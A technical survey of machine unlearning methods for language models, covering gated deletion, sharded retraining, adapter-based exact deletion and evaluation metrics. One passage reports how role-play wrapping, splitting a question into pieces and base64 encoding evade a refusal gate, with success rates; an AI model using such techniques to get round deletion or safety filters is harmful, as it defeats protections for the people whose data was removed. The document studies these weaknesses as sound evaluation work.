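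To delete something, the system stores the vector of the forget request. When a prompt arrives, the system finds the most similar stored vector. If the cosine similarity reaches a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the benchmark, the system returns a stock refusal. Otherwise, the base model answers. When the embedder was trained without the look-alikes, the system refused nearly every forget query, but more than 40 percent of its refusals were mistakes.

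Bae and colleagues tested deletion with paraphrased questions. The table gives word overlap with the right answer, except for CommonsenseQA. The TruthfulQA columns come from a separate sequence of deletions covering 817 questions about popular misconceptions.

| Stage | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set | TruthfulQA look-alikes | CommonsenseQA during the TruthfulQA deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
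| Before | about 0.51 | 0.973 | about 0.70 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.969 | 0.607 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.969 | 0.607 | 0.819 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.961 | 0.593 | 0.815 |

In a ten-stage test on RETURN, a benchmark about real people, the system had to hide half of the facts about each person and keep the rest. Bae and colleagues report negligible losses on everything it should keep. The system has more trouble with the look-alike questions in the table, which resemble deleted questions but ask for something else. For example, a look-alike asks for EU countries known for wine production, while the deleted question asks for those with large oil reserves. Since the base model never changes, the drop from 0.70 to 0.59 comes entirely from wrongful refusals.

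### Misses and false alarms

A gate that catches 90 percent of forget queries lets the other 10 percent reach the base model, which answers as if nobody had asked for a deletion. If each rewording of a query has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries five wordings will get at least one through 41 percent of the time. CURaTE caught 93 percent of paraphrased forget queries on average across its four benchmarks. A miss may matter less in O3, because its minimum weight of 0.5 means that even a missed prompt gets half of the layer.

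A gate can get good retention scores even if it fails to act on most of the data it should forget. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* describes a router that chooses among separate adapters in an image classifier. After 30 deletions, accuracy was 59.5 percent on retained classes, almost the original level, but it was also 59.1 percent on the deleted classes, so the router had preserved those as well.

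False alarms add up over removal requests. If 50 requests each have an independent gate that wrongly acts on 2 percent of ordinary prompts, the share of ordinary prompts that trigger at least one gate is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, each gate would have to wrongly act on no more than 0.04 percent of ordinary prompts.

O3 is exposed to this problem because it takes the largest weight from all its detectors, so a new request can raise the weight on an ordinary prompt but never lower it. Gao and colleagues report each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random forget-set question as closer to the deleted data than a random other question. The AUROC is above 99 percent for the ScienceQA requests, but 93 percent for the third TOFU request when the other questions are about the remaining invented authors. If both groups' scores follow bell curves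 of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 93 percent that catches 90 percent of forget queries also flags about 21 percent of the others. At 99 percent, it flags about 2 percent. Retained accuracy on TOFU hardly fell, so the LoRA must leave many wrongly flagged questions answerable. Detectors for similar requests also tend to make the same mistakes, so they wrongly flag fewer prompts in total than they would if their mistakes were independent.

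GRUN adds together the gated corrections from all requests, so small leaks on retained data accumulate. A gate that averages 0.02 on retained data has almost no effect alone, but 50 such gates are as strong as one fully open gate if their corrections point the same way. At 0.09, the highest average for an NPO gate, this takes about 11 requests. The coefficient c reduces the sum but also weakens forgetting.

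CURaTE uses one embedder and one threshold, but each vector it stores adds another chance of a false match. On CommonsenseQA, the relative loss rose from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.3 percent as the store grew to 817 entries. If each entry contributed independently at that rate, 200,000 entries would block 96 percent of such questions. This estimate is pessimistic because real entries overlap and the stored misconceptions are unusually close to common-sense questions. On TOFU, 400 entries blocked none of the questions about real authors or world facts. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that ten stages don't show how the method would perform with thousands or millions of requests.

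Benchmarks also make gates look more accurate than they would be in use, because so many of the test prompts are forget queries. About 90 percent of CURaTE's refusals were correct in testing. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 concerns deleted data, and that a gate catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it blocks 900 correctly and 19,980 by mistake, so only about 4 percent of its refusals are correct.

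### Reworded and indirect questions

A gate trained on particular wordings may miss the same question when it is reworded. Bae and colleagues found that O3 forgot ScienceQA questions well in their original form, with accuracy between 4.6 and 20.7 percent, but failed to generalise to paraphrases. Gao and colleagues' own attack on the detector altered individual characters. This lowered the AUROC by less than a point, but it tests misspelling more than rephrasing. GRUN still forgot the questions when GPT-4 paraphrased them, with forget-set ROUGE no higher than 0.044.

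Deliberate evasion is harder to stop. On RETURN, with a threshold of 0.8, CURaTE caught 78 percent of prompts that wrapped the question in role-play, but only 41 percent of those that split it into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these rates to 96 percent and just over 65 percent, but also caused more false alarms. Encoding the question in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, removed most of the meaning the embedder uses.

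A gate that reads only the prompt could miss an indirect question. For example, a request for novelists from a certain city may not resemble the deleted data, but the answer could still name a deleted author. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, place small gates in the last few blocks of a frozen model and apply them at every token, which should also cover the model's own output. Each gate multiplies selected entries of the hidden vector, so here 0 means full suppression and 1 means no change. On the largest TOFU request, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forgotten text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retained text, so they removed nearly a fifth of the selected activity in text they should have left unchanged. On adversarial questions about real people, the model recalled 5.2 percent of the deleted facts, compared with 25 percent for the best competing method.

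### The cost of checking every prompt

Gao and colleagues estimate that O3 adds 5.6 percent to the computation of running the model and 11.6 percent to its storage. The added 709 million operations, compared with 13,215 million for Llama 2, match a single pass through RoBERTa-large. But O3 makes one such pass per unlearning request, so after 50 requests, checking a prompt would take about 2.7 times as much computation as Llama 2's own pass over it. Running the detectors in parallel saves time but not computation. Gao and colleagues suggest reusing the language model's vectors, which they expect would remove about 95 percent of the extra work.

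CURaTE computes one vector per prompt, however many requests it has stored. On RETURN, it processed a stage of deletions in 0.04 seconds, compared with 328 for O3, and checked a query in 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.05. Searching a million stored vectors took 623 milliseconds. An approximate search cut this to 115 milliseconds but found only about 79 percent of the nearest entries, so it could miss a stored request that matches the prompt.

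### Unlearning or filtering

Critics argue that none of this is unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, defines unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the data. By that standard, a router that leaves the original model intact is "system-level control or filtering", because the old behavior can return if someone removes the router or it misjudges a prompt. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing data's influence on the parameters from suppressing outputs, and warns that confusing the two misleads people about what these methods can do for legal compliance.

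Bae and colleagues reply with a wider definition, "behavioral unlearning", whose goal is for the system to promptly stop giving out the flagged information and lose nothing else. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise calls suppression a "more pragmatic alternative", since complete removal is hard to guarantee. Gao and colleagues add that users of a closed model can't tell whether the company is running the unlearned version. Cryptographic proofs could show which version is running, and they would work equally well for a gated system.

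Ren and colleagues also question whether the usual alternative removes anything. They unlearned TOFU authors with NPO and with gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a retain term, and examined the models' hidden vectors. The vectors for questions about deleted authors had moved to a separate region, far from those for retained authors and for authors the model had never encountered. If a model had lost the data, its vectors for deleted and never-seen authors would be similar. Adding a question about a deleted author to an ordinary question also made the models worse at answering the ordinary one. The researchers conclude that methods based on gradient ascent teach a model to detect the data and suppress its answer. GRUN does this explicitly.

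This is a good argument against describing gradient ascent as removal, but it doesn't show that gating removes knowledge. Ren and colleagues concede that GRUN does not achieve true unlearning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that simple prompts and filters do well on popular unlearning benchmarks, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method has removed knowledge.

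A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep the gate in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The vectors that O3 and CURaTE keep are computed from the deleted data, like the matrices in EUL's merge. A company using O3 or CURaTE would therefore respond to a person's erasure request by adding an entry about them to a permanent store.

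## Deleting data by discarding the layers that learned it

A company that has not yet trained on its customers' data can train small, separate parts of a model on different portions of that data from the start. It can then delete a person's data exactly by discarding or retraining the parts trained on it, without a gate or a permanent store of vectors. Deciding how finely to divide the data is hard because a part trained on one person's records would learn almost nothing, while losing a part trained on everyone's would be as bad as losing the whole model.

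### Shards, slices and checkpoints

Most exact methods build on SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2019. SISA splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by majority vote. It also divides each shard into slices. Training begins with slice 1, continues with slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, and the operator saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. To delete a record, the operator goes back to the checkpoint saved just before adding the record's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

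Bourtoule and colleagues give the best-case speed-up over full retraining as (R + 1)S/2 for S shards and R slices, which is 510 with 20 shards and 50 slices. This applies only when the record is in the last slice. Averaged over all slices, the operator has to repeat about two thirds of the shard's training, because the late stages use the most data and nearly always need repeating. The average speed-up for one request is therefore about 30.

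Handling several requests together shrinks the speed-up much further. The measured speed-ups were 4.63 times for 8 requests on shopping records, 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight random requests involve data in about 7 of the 20 shards, 18 requests in about 12, and 39 requests in about 17, which probably explains most of the difference.

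Accuracy fell by less than two points on the first two tasks but by 19.45 points on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so each model was trained on few examples of any one class. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the ImageNet drop to about two points. This is encouraging for language models, since companies nearly always fine-tune an existing one.

Storage is a bigger obstacle for them. Twenty shards with 50 slices each need about 1,000 checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, those checkpoints take up about 14 terabytes.

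### Storing adapters in place of models

Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, reduced the storage with a version called SISA-A. They froze BERT-base, a small model for classifying text, and trained only adapters on each shard, so each checkpoint contains just the adapters. These make up 1 to 5 percent of the parameters. At that rate, the 14 terabytes above would become 140 to 700 gigabytes.

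The experiments used five shards and three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST), spotting duplicate questions (QQP), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The baseline was a single model retrained without the deleted data.

| Task | Baseline accuracy | SISA-A accuracy | Baseline retraining | SISA-A retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1,580 s | 147 s |
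| QQP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1,750 s | 145 s |
| MNLI | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1,868 s | 145 s |

These times give speed-ups of 11- to 13-fold. The paper claims 100-fold, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. It lists the gain on SST as 9,748 percent, but the times give 975 percent. A version that trained only a final layer on top of BERT needed even less compute, but it was 20 to 30 points less accurate than SISA-A.

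Retraining time also depends on the order of the data. When data from the customers most likely to leave was in the last slices, retraining time stayed about the same as deletion requests accumulated. To order its data this way, a company would need to predict which customers will leave.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say they cannot extend the method to models that write text, because it relies on voting over labels. A company could average the models' next-token probabilities instead, but generating each token would then require running each shard's model once.

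### One group of LoRAs per slice

SISA-A still requires some training after each deletion request. The company can postpone this training by running an older checkpoint, but once it has received requests to delete data from the first slice of every shard, it has no usable checkpoint left.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, designed S3T to delete data without any training for as long as possible. S3T keeps the shards and slices but gives each slice its own group of LoRAs at its own depth in the model. Training runs from the top layers, nearest the output, downwards:

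1. The top group trains on slice 1, with all the other LoRAs switched off.
2. The next group down trains on slices 1 and 2, with the top group frozen.
3. Each further group trains on one more slice than the group above it, until the lowest group has trained on all of them.

The researchers also tried starting at the bottom, but that training did not converge.

Suppose there are five slices and someone requests the deletion of data in slice 3. The LoRAs in the third, fourth and fifth groups were all trained on that slice, so the operator sets them to zero. This restores the model exactly as it was after the second stage, when it had been trained only on slices 1 and 2. A SISA operator would load an old checkpoint to do the same, but S3T needs one stored copy instead of five. The model also loses what it learned from slices 4 and 5, which nobody asked to delete.

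If a deletion request covers data in slice 1, the operator has to switch off every group and keep only the base model, because all the groups have trained on that slice.

S3T therefore trains several sets of LoRAs for each shard, each on the same slices in a different order. The simplest way to vary the order is to rotate the slices. The table shows which slices each set still covers in a shard of four slices.

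| Training order | After a request in slice 1 | After another in slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

The operator always runs the set that covers the most slices, so the shard goes from four to three and then two. With only the first order, the first request would have made the shard unusable.

Rotations don't cover every case well. If deletion requests affect slices 1 and 3, the best surviving set covers only one of the two intact slices. A set trained in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 would have kept both. Four slices have 24 possible orders, and the company has to decide how many to train. If it knows which slices are most likely to receive requests, it can use a matching algorithm to pick orders that place those slices late.

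### How many requests S3T can absorb

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define the deletion rate as the expected number of requests before the whole system needs retraining from scratch. For example, a system might have five shards of four slices each, with each request hitting one of the 20 slices at random. If each shard is trained on its slices in a single order, the system fails once requests have hit all five first slices. The first of these hits takes 20/5 = 4 requests on average, the second takes 20/4 = 5, and the last three take 6.7, 10 and 20, so the deletion rate is about 46.

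With four rotations, every slice comes first in one of the orders, so the system fails only when requests have hit all 20 slices. That takes 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 72 requests. For m shards, L slices per shard and B orders, the general result is approximately

mL · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m · min(B, L)))

This sum grows logarithmically, so each additional order adds less than the one before. For an image model with five shards of six slices, increasing the adapter storage from 0.21 to 1.26 gigabytes raised the measured deletion rate only from 66 to 124. Having more orders than slices doesn't raise the rate, though it can leave a better set available after deletions.

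The rotations improve quality more than they extend how long a shard lasts. After two random requests to the same four-slice shard, a single order has a 25 percent chance of still covering at least two slices, because both requests must miss slices 1 and 2. With the four rotations, the chance is 75 percent.

### S3T's accuracy before and after deletions

The experiments cover models with 86 million to 13 billion parameters. Before any deletions, training in slices worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives scores for three Llama models fine-tuned in four slices on Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions.

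| Model and test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 46.3 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, ARC-Challenge | 49.0 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, TruthfulQA | 36.9 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 46.6 | 48.5 |

The only test that tracked accuracy after each request used image classifiers, with the data split into five shards of four slices each. SISA had no working model left after about 40 requests, close to the 46 that the formula predicts. S3T with four slice orders lasted longer, was more accurate throughout, and came close to a version with all 24 orders. Over 1,000 requests, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to delete data, and full retraining took 25 times as long, even counting the times S3T had to start again.

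For the Llama models, the researchers report only how scores change as slices are removed. Most scores barely moved, apart from ARC and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is limited evidence that a model can lose slices without much harm, because the base model already has most of the ability these tests measure. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B scores 41.3 without fine-tuning and 43.6 with S3T, so losing every slice would lower the score by 2.3 points. A company that fine-tunes on its own records, which the base model has never seen, could lose much more. Some text classifiers built on RoBERTa, an older and weaker model, lost considerably more.

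The model's depth also limits the number of slices. On one classification task, giving each slice a single layer worked badly, and the Llama runs used eight or ten layers per slice. With only four slices, the shard loses at least a quarter of its data after one person's deletion request, even if the best possible order is still available. The company must also train all the orders before launch.

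### Estimating the new adapter

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduce LLMEraser in *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs*. The method keeps a single adapter and estimates what it would have been if trained without the deleted data. This saves time but doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is completely removed, so it is approximate unlearning.

It relies on influence functions, a tool from statistics. Fine-tuning on n examples looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the examples' gradients cancel out. Taking an example away upsets this balance, and the weights have to move until the gradients cancel again. The estimated move is

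Δ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the removed example's loss and H, the Hessian, describes how the average gradient changes as the weights move.

For instance, let the adapter be one number θ, and let the loss on an example z be ½(θ − z)². With the examples 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best θ is their mean, 3. When we remove the 6, g = 3 − 6 = −3 and H = 1, so the formula moves θ by −0.75, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 would give their mean, 2. The formula moves θ too little because H still includes the removed example. The error is small when the deleted share of the data is small, at least for a loss this simple.

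Ding and colleagues never write out H, which would have 4.3 billion entries for a LoRA with 65,536 parameters. Instead, they look for the Δ that satisfies HΔ = g/n by minimising ½ΔᵀHΔ − Δᵀg/n in small batches, which requires only products of H with a vector. The same approach can correct a record if g is the gradient for the wrong version minus the gradient for the right one.

The deletion test used a version of Llama-2-7B that predicted which books a reader would like, and the request removed 5 percent of the training data. The score is the chance that the model ranks a liked book above a disliked one. The retrained model scored 0.6357, LLMEraser 0.6319 and gradient ascent 0.6187. The original model, with nothing deleted, scored 0.6400. LLMEraser's score therefore differs from the retrained model's by 0.0038, and the original model's differs by 0.0043. The test shows little damage but gives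 almost no evidence about whether the model forgot the data.

The correction test is more convincing. The researchers reversed 40 percent of the yes-or-no labels used to train a model on questions about images, which lowered its accuracy to 71 percent. LLMEraser raised it to 81 percent, compared with 84 percent after retraining on the correct labels.

In a separate timing test, LLMEraser took 1,400 seconds, compared with 54,000 for retraining and 18,000 for SISA. However, it needs access to the training set and has an estimation error that Ding and colleagues call inherent. They don't test long sequences of updates, in which errors could build up. Each estimate assumes that the adapter is at a minimum of the loss, which is no longer quite true after one approximate update.

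### Requests that depend on the model's answers

Exact deletion can also fail. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that SISA yields the same distribution of models as full retraining only if the deletion requests do not depend on anything the company has published. In practice they may well depend on it, since a person might ask for deletion because of what a model revealed about them.

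Their counterexample has three shards and a training set in which every example appears twice. The models are lookup tables that give the right label for examples in their own shard and a dummy answer for all others. The vote is right when an example's two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. Suppose people then delete exactly the examples the system gets right. Every remaining example has both copies in one shard and gets one correct vote out of three, so the system is wrong about all of them. Retraining from scratch would shuffle the remaining examples into new shards, and the system would again be right about roughly two thirds of them.

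None of the remaining models in this example has trained on deleted data, so SISA still meets its narrower guarantee. The problem is that the division of the remaining data now depends on the data that people deleted.

Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in real image classifiers. They guessed that each training example belonged to the published shard model most confident about it, and deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards then tended to be less accurate than the others. After full retraining, neither half would have an advantage.

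They propose adding noise to the published predictions so that the predictions reveal little about how the data was divided. Each prediction uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the company has to retrain everything. The researchers concede that their theorem gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings, although modest noise during training stopped their own attack. S3T also keeps its original division of the data after each deletion, so the same objection should apply to it.

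### Removable parts inside the base model

SISA-A and S3T can delete only what the adapters learned, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that no deletion request concerns the base model's original training data. If a customer's complaint was also posted on a public forum that the base model trained on, switching off the LoRA that learned it doesn't remove what the base model learned from the forum. To make that data deletable too, a developer has to build removable parts into the model during pretraining, the base model's original training.

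*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which weights each text can change. The method adds neurons to some layers and masks the gradients so that text on a chosen subject mainly updates those neurons. During training, every prediction still uses the whole network. Afterward, the developer deletes the added neurons and briefly fine-tunes the rest of the network to repair the damage.

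Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of those stories were labelled, the method removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests, they also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the other neurons learn less from them. The method also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep.

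In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed just 20 virology-related words to a set of neurons. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). After a short repair and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the masks in a method called SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each block for biology. Labelled biology articles could update only the reserved part. They switched that part off for a sample of other articles, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. SGTM needed 5 to 6 percent more computation to match an ordinary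 model on general text.

With the reserved part set to zero, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to recover its old performance in that subject, as many as a model that had never trained on biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles the internal vectors that a finished model produces for unwanted text, needed 50.

The separation is not perfect. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The rest of the model learned as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7 percent. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

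Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the idea in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the operator can switch each one off for users who don't need it. Across these model sizes, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model trained without that data. The method suits hazardous knowledge, where the developer chooses the subject, but not requests from individuals, because nobody knows before training who will ask, and a module for each person isn't feasible.

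All these methods also require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start from an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. Hazardous text then trains only the copies, while general text trains only the original experts, which gradually lose their hazardous knowledge. Finally, the developer removes the copies.

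On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 points and changed MMLU by less than three. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent with REX, but from 44.1 to 78.3 percent with RMU, close to the original model's 83.2. REX still leaves some of the knowledge in the original experts and in the attention layers, which the relocation never changes, so the developer finishes with a light round of RMU to suppress it.

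## Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one

Systems that discard adapters, such as S3T, can guarantee a deletion through their procedure. An unlearning layer comes with no such guarantee, so the company needs evidence that the deletion worked. The usual evidence is a comparison with a model retrained on only the remaining data. The retrained model's score on the forget set is the target, and an unlearned model can score above or below it.

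### How close EUL comes to retraining

Chen and Yang retrained T5 for every request size they tested. The table shows accuracy on the deleted IMDB data and ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words with the reference summary) on the deleted SAMSum data.

| Task, model and share deleted | Original | Retrained | EUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, T5-base, 0.5% | 100 | 92.5 | 65.7 |
| IMDB, T5-base, 10% | 100 | 90.2 | 57.2 |
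| IMDB, T5-3B, 0.5% | 100 | 94.8 | 70.2 |
| SAMSum, T5-base, 0.5% | 70.2 | 42.4 | 38.4 |
| SAMSum, T5-base, 10% | 70.2 | 41.4 | 33.0 |
| SAMSum, T5-3B, 0.5% | 74.2 | 50.4 | 41.0 |

The retrained classifier was trained without the deleted reviews, so they are like any other new reviews for it. After the smallest deletion request, the retrained T5-base labels 92.5 percent of them correctly, almost the same as its 92.8 percent on the test set. EUL scores 93.0 percent on the test set but only 65.7 percent on the deleted reviews. On those reviews, the original model scores 7.5 points above the retrained model and EUL scores 26.8 points below it, so by this measure the original model is closer to the retrained one than EUL is.

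EUL does much better on summaries. On the smallest SAMSum request, the original model is 27.8 points from the retrained model, while EUL is only 4.0 points away. Retraining causes a large drop in score here because a model can't learn the wording of a particular summary from other summaries. EUL still lowers the score more than retraining does, and the gap grows to 8.4 points when the request covers 10 percent of the data.

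EUL also raised the masked-word loss more than retraining did. On the smallest IMDB request, retraining raised it from 1.46 to 1.52, while EUL raised it to 1.78, an increase more than five times as large.

### Whether a lower score is better

Chen and Yang count a lower score on the forget set as better, following earlier work that judged unlearning by the model's errors on deleted data. Their stated goal is for the new model's outputs on the forget set to share no information with the original's, which is stricter than matching a retrained model. A retrained classifier fails this standard because it still agrees with the original on 92.5 percent of the deleted reviews. This goal makes sense when a developer wants an answer gone however the model arrives at it. For example, someone removing weapons knowledge would not accept a model that can work out the same instructions from other chemistry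 texts.

Even for this goal, the lowest possible score is not the best. If half of the deleted reviews are positive, outputs that share no information with the original model's would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy below that also reveals information, because anyone who flips the answers of a classifier with 5 percent accuracy gets 95 percent of them right.

Chen and Yang's test with mislabelled data is close to this case. They changed the labels of 10 percent of the IMDB training reviews, trained T5-base on the result, and then used each method to delete those reviews.

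| Model | Accuracy on test reviews | Agreement with the changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| Retrained | 92.5 | 12.6 |
| EUL | 93.0 | 5.0 |

With only two labels, a model that doesn't give the wrong label gives the right one. If every changed label was wrong, the retrained model labels about 87.4 percent of these reviews correctly and EUL about 95.0 percent. EUL then does better on the deleted reviews than on the test reviews, which it was not trained on, because pushing it away from the wrong labels moved it towards the right ones. For someone cleaning up a dataset, EUL's 5.0 is a better result than the retrained model's 12.6. It is a worse deletion, because the deleted reviews still influence the model.

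For privacy requests, matching the retrained model is the better standard. Unusual errors on someone's data reveal the deletion request and give users worse results than necessary.

### Forget quality

TOFU's measure of forgetting, forget quality, tests whether an unlearned model and a retrained one behave differently on the deleted questions. Maini and colleagues compute it from the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 rewords the true answer and writes five false answers in a similar form. The ratio is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the reworded true one, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the false answers average 0.2 and the true one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.4. The true answer is reworded because training inflates the probability of the exact wording.

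The truth ratios of all deleted questions form one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap D between the two cumulative curves, where each curve gives the share of questions with a ratio below a given value. When both models answer the same n questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues use gives

p = 2 · e^(−nD²)

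with a maximum of 1. This p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that the models differ detectably, so here the developer hopes for a high value.

| Gap D | 40 questions (1% of authors) | 200 questions (5%) | 400 questions (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
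| 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A high p-value does not prove that the models are alike, because the test may have had too few questions to detect a difference. A gap of 0.2 easily passes the test with 40 questions but clearly fails it with 400, so forget quality can't be compared between requests of different sizes.

The test is also somewhat lenient because it assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. This tends to make the p-values too high. Maini and colleagues compared three retrained models with one another on retained and on deleted data, and all six p-values were at least 0.76. Under the test's assumptions, they should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1.

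Even so, the early methods failed. When Maini and colleagues had Phi-1.5 forget 1 percent of the authors, every method ended with a p-value below 0.001, which with 40 questions means a gap of more than 0.43. On larger requests, some models passed only after they had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish assigns similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can match those of the retrained model. Forget quality therefore means little unless model utility is measured too.

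### Forget Degree and Retain Utility

Xu and colleagues use a simpler score. They take the geometric mean of three measures on the forget set: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L, and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Call this F for the unlearned model and FQ for the retrained one. Then

Forget Degree = 1 − |F/FQ − 1|

with negative values set to zero. Retain Utility is the same formula applied to the retained data. A model can lose points on either score by being too good. Suppose the retrained model has an FQ of 0.40.

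| F of the unlearned model | F/FQ | Forget Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, hardly anything forgotten | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.50, too little forgotten | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.40, same as retrained | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.30, too much forgotten | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, model destroyed | 0 | 0 |

Two models can both have a Forget Degree of 0.75 even though one retains some of the deleted data and the other has lost knowledge it could have learned from other data. A company answering a privacy request therefore needs F and FQ as well as the Forget Degree to tell which problem its model has.

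Applied to single measures from EUL's tables, the formula would give the original model 0.92 and EUL 0.71 for accuracy on the smallest IMDB request. For ROUGE-1 on SAMSum, it would give the original model 0.34 and EUL 0.91. The IMDB scores show that a model that has forgotten nothing can score well whenever the retrained model does well on the deleted data.

Averaging can also hide errors. If the retrained model scores 0.4 on every deleted question, and an unlearned model scores 0.8 on half of them and zero on the rest, their averages are equal. The unlearned model then gets a perfect Forget Degree, although it still recalls half of the data. A KS test on the scores would give a gap of 0.5 between the two distributions.

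### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is used to infer whether a model was trained on a given text. If the attack can't distinguish deleted texts from ones the model was never trained on, it has detected no trace of the deleted texts.

After deletion requests covering 1 percent of the data, Chen and Yang used the vectors from T5-base's final layer to train a classifier to tell deleted texts from retained ones. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

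| Model | IMDB | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.542 | 0.510 |
| Retrained | 0.550 | 0.522 |
| EUL | 0.566 | 0.530 |
| Gradient reversed on the forget set | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Chen and Yang treat accuracy near 0.5 as good. But before any deletion, the model has trained on both groups, so there is no difference in membership to find. Retraining creates a real difference, yet accuracy on IMDB rises only from 0.542 to 0.550. Since accuracy barely changes even after a complete deletion, it can't show whether EUL achieved one. Chen and Yang also report that the classifiers converged poorly even on the data used to train them.

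Error rates from the same experiments show that a cruder attack works better. An attacker reads a review, judges whether it is positive, and guesses "deleted" if the model labels it wrongly and "retained" otherwise. EUL mislabels 35.6 percent of the deleted reviews and none of the retained ones, so with equal numbers of each, the attacker is right 67.8 percent of the time. Against the retrained model, the attacker is right 54.2 percent of the time. EUL mislabels 7.0 percent of new reviews, so in an equal mixture of deleted and new reviews, a mislabelled review is about five times as likely to be deleted as new.

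In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in methods that change a model's own weights. They had Llama-3.2-1B forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors and computed a privacy score from four membership attacks. The forgetting score in the table rises as the model reveals less of the deleted data.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
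| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
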